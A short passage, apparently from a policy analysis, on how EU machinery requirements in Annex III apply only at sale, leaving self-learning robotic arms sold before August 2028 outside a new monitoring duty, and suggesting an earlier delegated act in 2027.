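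Neither approach does much for arms already in use by August 2028. The requirements in Annex III apply when a machine is sold, so an arm sold in July 2028 could adjust its own detector every night for ten years without the new monitoring duty ever applying to its manufacturer. The Commission can reduce this problem by acting earlier, because August 2028 is only the deadline and the EU provided for several delegated acts. It could adopt a short one in 2027 on monitoring and feedback loops for systems that keep learning, and leave the rest until the standards are ready.
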